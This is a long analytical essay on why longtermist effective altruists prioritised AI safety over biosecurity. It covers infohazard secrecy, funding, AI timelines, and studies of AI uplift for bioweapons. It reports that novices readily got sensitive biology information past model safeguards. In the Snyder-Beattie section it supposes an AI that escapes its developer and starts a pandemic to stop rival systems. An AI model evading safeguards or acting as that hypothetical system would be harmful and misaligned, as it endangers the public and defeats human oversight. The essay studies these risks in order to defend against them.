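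*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applied the concept to biology and argued that how open scientists should be depends on who might misuse a finding. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, such as states, they could probably discover an easy idea themselves, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. If they are numerous and unskilled, publishing the same idea may give many of them something they could not have worked out alone. The paper advised scientists to look for hazards before starting a project, and to release results in whatever way helps defenders most relative to attackers.

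Secrecy backfired in one case. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. That made it harder for others to develop a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories finally received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

### How caution limits recruitment

People who work on the worst pandemics rarely publish their threat models, detailed accounts of who might cause a catastrophe and how. A newcomer has to accept other people's word on the size of the problem or learn about it privately from someone senior, who must first decide whether the newcomer is trustworthy. These conversations take time from a few busy people and leave nothing in writing for the next newcomer.

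Montazeri (2023), who held an Open Philanthropy scholarship, argued in *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* that Open Philanthropy in effect controlled all efforts to build a biosecurity community within EA. In Montazeri's view, its staff were especially cautious, even compared with some other experts, and had too little time for the one-to-one conversations in which others could have learned and criticised their reasoning. Junior people therefore deferred to senior ones without knowing their reasons. A researcher who read a draft complained that beginners fixated on a few approved projects, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. One of Montazeri's mentors added that advocates couldn't fully explain their policy proposals, which made people outside EA suspicious.

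Readers mostly recognised the problem but disagreed about its causes. The head of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, another funder, thought information hazards were only one of many reasons the field was opaque. Effective Giving also withheld information because of the time needed to write it up, donor relationships and public relations, and these obstacles seemed easier to fix. A commenter who advises on policy pointed out that advocates can justify most proposals by citing the risk of natural pandemics or laboratory accidents, without mentioning the worst threats.

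That doesn't help a longtermist choose between biosecurity and AI, though it may satisfy a government. An EA group organiser reported that members, including biologists and engineers well suited to the field, dismissed biological risk because the public case against it was easy to make and the threat models that might rebut it were private. Tessa Alexanian, who works in biosecurity, replied that few people outside EA care whether a biological threat is existential or merely catastrophic. Within EA, that distinction largely determines how biosecurity ranks against AI.

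Secrecy can also harm the careers of people who do join. One commenter had avoided some potentially more valuable projects because they involved sensitive information, and noted that junior researchers who can't publish their work have trouble proving their competence.

Newcomers to AI safety could read leading researchers' disagreements on public forums, take an open course and post their own criticisms. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, offered cash prizes to anyone with a promising idea for one of its open problems. Newcomers could thus show talent before anyone senior had agreed to meet them. Guidance for newcomers to biosecurity, by contrast, advises them to consult others, ideally senior people, before publishing a blog post or launching a hackathon.

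AI safety work also involves secrecy. The EA Forum's *Information hazard* page lists the AI company Conjecture's internal policy on sensitive information, dated July 2022. But the main arguments for worrying about AI were public, so recruiters could use them.

Far more people now work on AI safety than on existential risk from biology. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* (2026) cites an estimate that about 160 people work full-time on the latter. MATS, a single AI safety programme, trains more people than that in a year.

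### Was the caution worth its cost?

In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, eleven established biosecurity experts disagreed about whether their field was too secretive. One had struggled even to define the problem when starting out, because colleagues wouldn't state it. Another said, in a criticism close to Kantrowitz's warning, that a small number of people had used information hazards to accumulate power, and that these people made too many mistakes in areas others could check to deserve so much trust elsewhere. A third thought that exciting stories about garage-built superweapons inspire attackers, and that an honest account of the expense, delays and likelihood of arrest would deter them.

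Other experts defended caution. One was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it. Another wanted biosecurity to recruit more experts but never become a popular movement, because publicity might attract attackers. For someone with that view, slow growth is partly intended.

Bakerlee and Alexanian make the fullest case for caution in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, which the education nonprofit BlueDot Impact adapted for its biosecurity course in 2024. Chris Bakerlee works on biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving. Under the guidance, participants should avoid brainstorming new ways to cause harm, stick to well-known historical examples where they can, and focus on defences that work against many pathogens. If better masks and cleaner air are the right response to most airborne threats, participants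 gain little from knowing the details of a particular one. Disclosure is also irreversible, and one person in a group of twenty-five can release an idea even if the other twenty-four keep it to themselves.

Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate the harm of early disclosure with a hypothetical weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. The design would become widely known in ten years anyway, so revealing it today means 30 years of exposure instead of 20, which raises the risk from that design by half. They say this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total 30-year risk, but that is true only if the 5% is itself a probability of catastrophe. If it is a share of the risk, as they describe it, the total rises by 2.5% of its previous value, for example from 2% to 2.05%.

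Using the smaller figure, if open discussion attracted enough good people to cut biological risk by a tenth, four or five such disclosures would cancel the benefit. These numbers are made up, but the real answer also depends on how many dangerous ideas people would reveal and how much the extra recruits would achieve. Outsiders have little hope of estimating the number of dangerous ideas, because the people who know of any are keeping them secret.

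Bakerlee and Alexanian agree that caution is "awful" for the field's thinking and makes it harder for newcomers to understand what is going on. Still, they doubt that many decisions about priorities depend on how a speculative threat would work. Historical weapons programmes and published research had been enough for them to make up their minds. But they were already in the field, and the group organiser's experience suggests that many others were not persuaded.

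### Why old norms might matter more after 2020

In *Bioinfohazards* (2019), Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complained that people in EA shut down conversations about biological risk by turning them into conversations about information hazards, even when the information was already available. They imagined a talented biology graduate who finds little discussion of the worst risks in EA, concludes that nobody there takes them seriously and works on something else. This caution may help explain why 18% of the most engaged members worked on AI in 2019 and only 4% on biosecurity. It can't by itself explain why AI's funding lead grew afterwards.

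A fixed limit on growth can start to matter when conditions change. Suppose mentoring and vetting prevent biosecurity from growing by more than 15% a year. While money and interest allow either field to grow by only 10%, the limit has no effect. If they later allow 40%, AI safety will be 5.4 times its original size after five years, while biosecurity will only have doubled. The same norms that previously had no effect would then account for most of the gap.

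This explanation fits the number of people in each field better than the funding. Longtermist biosecurity funding seems to have fallen by about half in the early 2020s, and a limit on growth wouldn't explain a decline. EA members' ratings of biosecurity rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, so secrecy didn't stop them from caring about pandemics, but it may have stopped them from committing to the field. In 2024, far more members called biosecurity a near-top priority than called it the top one, as people might if they accepted the problem's importance mostly on trust.

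### Credentials, jobs and other obstacles

Gregory Lewis, lead author on the biotechnology paper, replied to Crawford and colleagues that information hazards were often not the main reason for discretion. Biosecurity overlaps with mature fields such as public health, where others have already had many of the good ideas. Lewis had three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, yet at most expert meetings he attended, his credentials were average and his experience was well below average. Putting an idea into practice usually required support from governments, industry and scientists, and a careless newcomer could discredit it. AI safety was a much younger field with fewer established experts to persuade, so it might have grown faster even if biosecurity researchers had published everything.

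Jobs may have been scarce as well. In *Is biosecurity oversaturated?*, an engineering student estimated that technical posts attracted at least 50 qualified applicants each. This is weak evidence because the estimate relied on LinkedIn listings, where many applicants may not be serious. But a field that can't train its beginners may have plenty of them and still lack people able to lead a project.

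If secrecy were the main obstacle, projects with little to hide should have grown much faster than the rest. Work on respirators and cleaner indoor air reveals almost nothing useful to an attacker, yet perhaps fewer than 30 of the 160 people in the field work on broad defences of this kind. This suggests that other obstacles mattered a lot. One could reply that even harmless projects have to be justified. Montazeri calculated that high-end respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, and it is hard to justify spending that much without describing the disaster the respirators are for.

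*AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more* prompted a discussion of why EAs had chosen AI over biology. A commenter blamed a weak public case for existential risk and a lack of good routes into biosecurity, which the commenter attributed largely to information hazards. The post's author agreed that worries about information hazards had "smothered a lot of talent development", and thought that poor recruitment and communication were probably the biggest cause. The author also gave weight to higher pay, social influences and the excitement of AI, which had affected the author's own choices.

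### The expansion of 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving more than doubled its biosecurity commitments in 2025 and did so again in 2026. If the field grew as soon as the money came, funding may have been the constraint. The Cambridge Biosecurity Hub fits this explanation. Two volunteers founded it in November 2023 and attracted around 100 people to a conference a year later. One of them recalls on the EA Forum that by late 2025 the hub had more potential projects than it had the time and funding to support. It hired its first full-time employee that November, after Coefficient Giving agreed.

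But biosecurity recruitment changed at about the same time. In *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, Abbey, of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, wrote in early 2026 that biosecurity was now probably neglected relative to AI safety. Abbey credited much of AI safety's progress to programmes that recruit and train people, and wanted to broadly encourage work on four kinds of defence: protective equipment, barriers and sterilisation, early detection, and rapid medical countermeasures. Because these have less potential for misuse, organisers could recruit for them openly without publishing threat models. Anyone planning riskier work, such as looking for weaknesses by imagining attacks, could still consult Coefficient Giving's staff first.

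Bakerlee and Alexanian had recommended much the same defensive work by 2024, so a list of safe projects was not enough to make the field grow; the field also needed organisers and grants. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a public call for biosecurity proposals, with initial applications limited to 500 words.

Researchers have also been more open about at least one threat. In December 2024, scientists published a technical report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things normally use. The newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) reported statements by the United Nations, the World Health Organization and the British government on governing the technology. Publicity is useful here because preventing the threat depends on scientists and governments agreeing not to create the bacteria.

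Mirror life has also helped with recruitment arguments. In *Ajeya's quick takes*, Cotra urged a number of generalists to move from AI to biosecurity, even though she put existential risk from AI at 20–30% and from biology at only 1–3%. She thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had more straightforward work to do. One reader objected that it was very hard to get anyone to say what they were afraid of, and another could cite mirror life in reply.

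A rough calculation suggests that funding limited the field more in the early 2020s than it does now. The field then had about $20 million a year for perhaps 100 to 160 people, or $125,000 to $200,000 per person to cover salaries, equipment and overheads. Partway through 2026, Coefficient Giving had committed more than $150 million, which is over $900,000 for each of 160 people. Some of that money will pay for later years and for people the estimate leaves out, but the field hardly seems short of funds.

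*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* (2026), by a member of the Centre for Effective Altruism's groups team, identifies people as the main constraint. The author has helped launch mentored research programmes and found that their main limit was the number of available mentors. A commenter who works in the field added that much of its knowledge is still in private documents and chats that newcomers can't read.

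## The argument that advanced AI limits how long biosecurity work pays off

Shorter AI timelines raise the risk from AI, and some longtermists think they also make biosecurity work less valuable. A law that lowers the chance of an engineered pandemic does a little good each year it is in force. If transformative AI arrives in ten years and either removes the danger or kills everyone, a law that would have helped for a hundred years helps for only ten.

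The argument has four premises:

1. Engineered pandemics carry some risk of existential catastrophe every year.
2. Biosecurity work lowers that yearly risk, so its total value is the yearly reduction added up over the years it lasts.
3. Transformative AI will probably arrive soon.
4. Once it arrives, earlier biosecurity work will stop mattering, because AI will have solved the problem, made it irrelevant or changed the world too much for old plans to work.

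Longtermists call a danger like this a state risk, because it accumulates for as long as humanity stays exposed to it. Most of the danger from AI is a step risk, which comes from the transition to a new technology. Work on a step risk keeps its value even if the transition comes sooner, as long as the work is finished in time.

The argument was circulating before ChatGPT. A reader commented on the 2022 post *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* that a technology that needs 30 years to take effect is less than half as important to someone whose median date for AGI is 20 years away. That person thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive first. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, the chance that it won't have arrived within 30 years is about 35%.

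### From three to one to thirty to one

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30, or 3.3%. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 0.034% a year, or 0.34% over ten years. If the risk from AI is still 10% over those ten years, it is about thirty times the biological risk, up from three times over the century.

Keeping AI risk at 10% favors biosecurity, because Ord's figure allows for an even chance that nobody builds superhuman AI this century. Someone who is sure it will arrive within ten years should instead use Ord's estimate of a 20% chance that humanity loses control of it, which makes the ratio about 60 to 1.

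But few people are sure when AI will arrive, and the calculation treats a forecast as a deadline. Take a donor who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, a 30% chance that it arrives later in the century and a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. If AI arrives after five years on average in the first case and after 55 in the second, the expected time without it this century is about 39 years. The biological risk over 39 years is 1.3%, the AI risk is 80% × 20%, or 16%, and the ratio is 12 to 1. Just over half of those 39 years come from the 20% chance that AI doesn't arrive this century. *Enough about AI timelines* says people make the same mistake with their own projects when they assume that work must be finished by the median date to count, and forget that AI may well arrive later.

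Estimates of biological risk may also already include the discount for short AI timelines, so applying it again would count it twice. Ajeya Cotra put existential risk at 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, and her biological figure already took account of when superintelligence might arrive. She relied mostly on Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving and whose timelines were about as short as hers. Their figures imply that the risk from AI is 7 to 30 times the risk from biology, with no further discount needed for short timelines. If most of the biological risk falls in the next ten years, the middle of their range is about 0.2% a year, six times Ord's rate.

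### If the yearly risk changes

A constant yearly risk is the simplest assumption, but it isn't very likely. The table shows the results under some other assumptions, with the AI risk fixed at 10%.

| Biological risk | Total before AI arrives | AI risk ÷ biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, no transformative AI for a century | 3.3% | 3 |
| Constant, AI arrives in ten years | 0.34% | 30 |
| Rises steadily from zero over the century, AI arrives in ten years | 0.034% | 300 |
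| AI triples the yearly risk, then arrives in ten years | 1.0% | 10 |
| AI fits a century of biological research into those ten years | 3.3% | 3 |

If most of the risk in Ord's 1 in 30 estimate comes from biotechnology getting cheaper and more powerful, the risk is highest late in the century, and someone who expects advanced AI by the 2030s thinks that period will never come. Progress in biotechnology is one of the main reasons to work on biosecurity, but it therefore also strengthens this argument against it.

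The last row is based on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), which argues that nobody can yet make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that humanity will probably learn how within a hundred years. If AI produces a hundred years of progress in a decade, that knowledge will exist by 2036, even if every AI system refuses to help with weapons. On this view, the danger depends on how much research has happened, so a shorter period before transformative AI needn't contain less danger. The post allows that AI scientists might be safer than human ones for the same amount of research, and claims only that the risk per year goes up.

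Readers disagreed even about that. One objected that AI would also speed up the work of managing dangerous research, and compared this to cybersecurity, where defenders with a short head start can use a new model to patch the flaws it finds. Another thought that defenders have the advantage in software but doubted that the same is true in biology, and considered the United States worse prepared for a pandemic than before COVID-19. That reader also guessed that some states have been able to make a world-ending pathogen for decades but have had no reason to, which would mean that new knowledge matters less than who gets hold of it.

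The post was aimed at people who want to speed up AI because they think it would end other dangers, which is the same premise held by those who discount biosecurity. *Differential technological development* used a simple model based on the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 survey and found that faster progress towards advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that the effect of faster progress depends on which risk is larger, because delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but leaves humanity exposed to other risks for longer. At Ord's constant rate, a ten-year delay adds about a third of a percentage point of pandemic risk, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the AI risk from 10% to anything below about 9.7%.

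### Three ways AI could end the period

Researchers at Rethink Priorities examined the fourth premise as it applies to every cause, from factory farming to nuclear war. They found three versions of it and were sceptical of each.

In one version of the argument, aligned AI solves the biosecurity problem. The researchers questioned how it would do so, since even a brilliant design depends on factories, energy supplies, laws and politics to protect anyone, and intelligence alone doesn't remove those obstacles. They also pointed out that an AI able to solve everything else could presumably solve what remains of AI safety, so the same reasoning applies to AI safety as to other causes.

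There are two suggestions about how AI would end the danger from biology. The 2026 post suggests that a superintelligence could do so only by controlling what every person does with scientific knowledge, which many people would not call a good outcome. Snyder-Beattie's gentler suggestion, the "wrench hypothesis," is that anything that replicates must take in molecules and process them with delicate parts, so there should always be some other molecule that jams those parts. Antibiotics already work this way. With good enough technology, defenders could design ten such molecules for each new pathogen. He considers this speculative, but if it is true, the undercutting argument is stronger.

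Much of biosecurity's value would remain if aligned AI reduced biological risk without ending it. Suppose it cut the yearly risk by 80% after ten years. The following 90 years would then add about 0.55 percentage points of biological risk, after allowing for a 10% chance that AI has already caused a catastrophe. That is more than the 0.34 percentage points from the first ten years, and it lowers the ratio of AI risk to biological risk from 30 to about 11.

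In another version of the argument, misaligned AI destroys humanity and makes all other work pointless. A doner who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% should discount the later value of biosecurity by only 10%, because humanity survives in the other 90% of cases and still needs protection from pandemics. The Rethink Priorities researchers compared this with nuclear war, which would also make most other work pointless, yet hardly anyone concludes that all other work should stop. The discount is large only for someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe. Most of the tenfold fall in Ord's figure therefore depends on aligned AI solving the problem.

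In the remaining version of the argument, advanced AI will cause so much disruption that people should save their resources and make new plans afterwards. The researchers replied that the same uncertainty makes present plans for AI safety doubtful too, and that a field that pauses loses its experts. They also expected some facts to remain true after the disruption. These include the most useful facts for biosecurity: people will still breathe, and filters that stop small particles will still work.

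One reader thought the analysis missed the main reason for preferring AI, which is that AI matters more. Other work could keep all its value and still be a worse use of money. The researchers accepted that they had only examined whether AI makes work on other causes less valuable, though they doubted that AI always matters more than those causes. On Ord's estimates, the risk from AI is three times the risk from pandemics, even before any discount to biosecurity work for the arrival of advanced AI. A person can therefore put AI first and still reject the argument that it shortens how long biosecurity work pays off.

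Another reader suggested a milder claim, that transformative AI removes 50–90% of the value of other causes. The estimate of 39 expected years fits that range, implying a loss of about 60% compared with a full century. The researchers didn't want to replace one general rule with another, because AI can also make some work more valuable. If lack of knowledge is now the main obstacle to making a biological weapon and AI eliminates that obstacle, controls on the ingredients become much more important.

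### Surviving until transformative AI

One reply is that aligned AI in 2036 would not help people who die in a pandemic in 2031. Even if Ord's estimated risk is constant over time, the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic in the next ten years is about 1 in 300, which is very high compared with most risks governments insure against. Biosecurity therefore keeps some value, but it doesn't follow that the next dollar does more good there than in AI safety.

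A smaller pandemic could also affect how AI development goes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie cited a Center for Global Development estimate that there is an even chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. At a constant rate, that is a 24% chance within ten years. If such a pandemic raised the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, by distracting governments or reducing trust between rival countries, the expected increase over ten years would be 0.24 points, more than two-thirds of the direct risk of 0.34. The one-point figure is only a guess, and a pandemic could instead lower the risk if it slowed AI companies down and gave safety researchers more time.

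In an August 2025 interview, Wiblin presented Snyder-Beattie with the argument that advanced AI undercuts biosecurity work. According to this argument, if AGI is coming soon, a friendly one will have a better plan than any human, and a hostile one will release ten diseases at once and overwhelm whatever people have prepared. Snyder-Beattie thought both claims were too extreme.

Snyder-Beattie answered the first half by arguing that most of the defences are physical objects. AI will speed up information processing before it speeds up manufacturing, and designing a pathogen is mostly information work, while protecting a country takes hundreds of millions of masks and many air filters. A weaker hostile system might therefore do terrible damage even when stronger systems are on humanity's side. Attack is already much cheaper than defence. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States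 spent more than $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, and Snyder-Beattie estimated that making such a virus would cost between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of that. If AI made attack and defence cheaper by the same proportion, the attacker would keep the advantage.

Against the second half, he described an AI that has escaped from its developer but is far from all-powerful, and whose rivals will soon build something stronger. Such a system might start a pandemic to stop them, even if this had only a small chance of success. Good defences would make that option less attractive. Cotra excludes this scenario from her 1–3% because she counts it as AI risk, so her figures probably understate the value of biosecurity, though she doesn't think they do so by much.

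Snyder-Beattie admitted that his plan assumes somebody stops the attacker after the first release, and that it would be in trouble if a hostile AI also used cyberattacks and drones. The defences are most useful in the middle cases, where AI is dangerous but people can still fight back. The value of biosecurity under short timelines depends heavily on how likely those cases are. A sudden jump to superintelligence makes them unlikely, while slow progress could keep humanity in them for years. People who are optimistic about AI because they expect slow progress therefore have less reason than others to discount biosecurity.

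### Which biosecurity work loses the most

The tenfold fall from 3.3% to 0.34% applies only to work that would otherwise have lasted a century, and most work doesn't last that long. A reader of the Rethink Priorities analysis made this point about the malaria nets that charities distribute, which wear out in around three years, so AI arriving in ten years would not change their value.

The table applies the same reasoning to three kinds of biosecurity, assuming a constant yearly risk. The respirator figures come from Snyder-Beattie, who wants his main defences in place within two and a half years. The other figures are illustrative.

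| Work | Ready after | Useful years this century without AI | Useful years if AI arrives in year ten | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A respirator stockpile | 2.5 years | 20 | 7.5 | 63% |
| A law requiring DNA suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences | 4 years | 96 | 6 | 94% |
| A new method for developing drugs quickly | 12 years | 88 | 0 | 100% |

The stockpile loses least because it would have expired anyway. At the $10 each that Snyder-Beattie hopes to reach, respirators for 30 million essential workers would cost $300 million, and a donor who expects AI in ten years gets a bit over a third of the protection the same money would otherwise have bought. The law loses a far larger percentage but still provides six years of use, and it may cost very little to pass.

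Disinfecting indoor air could be quicker still. Propylene glycol, the chemical in stage fog, kills airborne microbes at concentrations too low to see. Snyder-Beattie's team has calculated that American industry already makes enough of a closely related chemical to treat all the country's industrial floor space and many of its homes. In a normally ventilated room, he expects it to cut airborne pathogens about thirtyfold. There is no plan for distributing it in an emergency, and in August 2025 nobody was working on one full-time. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* also favours respirators, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light over other work, given the field's limited resources.

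New drugs and vaccines do worst under this argument because they take a long time to develop and AI may soon do this kind of research better than people. Snyder-Beattie imagines a system that reads a new pathogen's genome, designs molecules to disable it and screens them for toxicity, but he doesn't think anyone could build it in two and a half years. Work that AI could take over later is a poor use of money now, unless it helps in the years before that happens.

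### Did it change anyone's plans?

Some evidence suggests that people took the argument seriously. The Rethink Priorities researchers had heard it often at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. People working on causes other than AI used it to question their own projects, and potential funders used it to question whether those causes were still worth supporting. According to another comment in the 2022 discussion, people were comparing expensive biosecurity projects, such as protective equipment and better detection, with a benchmark set by AI work. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who gave up promising projects because the projects might not reach their best results until 2029. None of these accounts names a biosecurity project that lost its funding, or a person who left the field, because of the argument.

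People who explain the choice of AI over biology, as in *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, often give other reasons, such as the secrecy around biological threats. Some of those best placed to act on the argument did the opposite. Cotra advised generalists to switch to biosecurity in October 2025, when her AI timelines were already short. Snyder-Beattie responded to AI progress by trying to move faster. When Wiblin asked whether AI was the reason for his deadline of two and a half years, he said "possibly," and added that even a 10% chance of AI speeding up weapons development was reason enough to sprint.

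The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million to AI and $65 million to biosecurity in 2025, which doesn't fit a strict ten-year cutoff either. If returns are logarithmic and the two fields are equally tractable, a donor who gave that much to AI and believed the ratio was 30 to 1 would have given about $12 million to biosecurity. The larger sum is consistent with a much weaker discount, or with a belief that AI was making biological risk worse.

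The timing also means the argument can't explain much of the earlier shift. Longtermist biosecurity funding was at its lowest between 2020 and 2023, when Cotra's median date for transformative AI was first 2050 and then 2040, so even a 20-year stockpile would have been usable for most of its life before transformative AI arrived. The argument gave leaders who already preferred AI before the pandemic another justification. It may have had more influence on people in biosecurity who were deciding whether to stay, but those who leave seldom publish their reasons.

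## The argument that most remaining biological risk now runs through AI

A longtermist who takes pandemics very seriously can still put AI first, by arguing that AI is becoming the main route to a catastrophic pandemic. An AI system could give expert help to someone with no training in biology, help trained people design new pathogens faster, or, if its makers lost control of it, use biotechnology against humanity. On this view, work that prevents any of this is also biosecurity work, so a donor who moves from biosecurity to AI safety hasn't given up on preventing pandemics.

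The argument holds only if AI accounts for most of the biological risk and AI safety work is a good way to reduce it. Most of the research so far concerns the size of the risk, especially from unskilled attackers. Researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task compared with the tools they had before, usually an internet connection and a search engine.

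### Early studies and the Virology Capabilities Test

In the first uplift studies, participants mostly looked up information or planned experiments on paper. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, found that existing research was at an early stage and often speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency.

Better evidence came in 2025 with the Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Virology experts wrote its 279 questions on laboratory methods and failed experiments, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and test-takers must identify all the true ones. That helps explain why experts, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and free use of the internet, got only about 22% right. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report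 that the leading AI model outperformed 94% of the virologists, even within their own specialities. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was scoring 58%.

The test measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability," according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another model with one of the highest scores. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model can guide someone through an attack. A person who learns why an experiment failed still needs the skill to carry it out.

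### What novices could do with AI

AI helps novices a lot with biology problems done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave hard problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the AI systems often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the result partly reflects knowledge already in the models. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

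AI helped much less in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked for eight weeks without instruction. Their tasks represented the main stages of building a virus, but used a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet, and the other half to also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

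The AI group did make more progress along the way. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of its members finished. Pooling the data afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

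Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it does make a very large effect unlikely for untrained people using mid-2025 models. Newer models may do better, and automation could make manual skill less important. According to *Risky Business*, a review of trends by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, automated laboratories are already making experiments much easier to run and may allow fully automated research within a decade.

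### What AI companies found and did

AI companies introduced safeguards before the laboratory trial was over. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections than its earlier models had. In Anthropic's trials, the model had given people notable help with acquiring biological weapons, though trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous, but could not rule out that it was.

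In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as having a "high" capability for biological risk, meaning it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI activated the safeguards for that level but acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" of such help. It then treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way. Both companies were acting as a precaution, so their decisions are fairly weak evidence that AI had already raised the risk.

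Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as past the first threshold and judged that it fell short of the second. But it called the second conclusion a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

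Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. Biology experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that had no safeguards. They gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. They rated most of the scenarios as largely feasible, but no expert has yet scored a Claude model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Its answers were overoptimistic and contained errors, some of them by a factor of ten. People with expertise were more likely to catch these errors, which suggests that the model may help trained attackers more than novices.

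Mythos 5.1 matched the best human participants on a biological design task set by the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Participants predict how well RNA sequences will work and then design better ones. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic considers skill at this task an early indicator of the ability to design new biological agents, but not sufficient for it.

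In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that its model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to solve a research problem with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who writes about each major AI release, agreed with Anthropic's decision, but complained that nobody knows what result would cross the threshold and doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in advance.

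These models reach the public with restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. Strict filters also block legitimate science. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring virology.

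Safeguards can also fail for mundane reasons. That same month, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported an 11-month gap in the company's protections. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the company knows more about them, so the gap may have done no harm. Still, relying on AI companies to contain biological risk means assuming that they will notice such gaps.

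### How forecasters estimate the yearly risk

Estimating how much of the biological risk comes from AI requires turning these test results into probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study that tried to do this by asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then gave new estimates under various assumptions about AI. The table shows the experts' medians, and the last column shows how much of each total exceeds the baseline.

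| Assumption | Yearly risk | Share above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | – |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 80% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 76% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 25% |

OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, though most participants had thought AI wouldn't do so until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that AI was responsible for about four-fifths of the risk by then. This share may be too low, since the baseline already includes some chance of help from AI.

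But a later survey found no such jump. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a very similar question after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. The two panels had different members, and perhaps many in the second had not heard about o3. The earlier experts may also have taken the test to represent a much broader ability than it measures.

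Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%. Of the 65 participants who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

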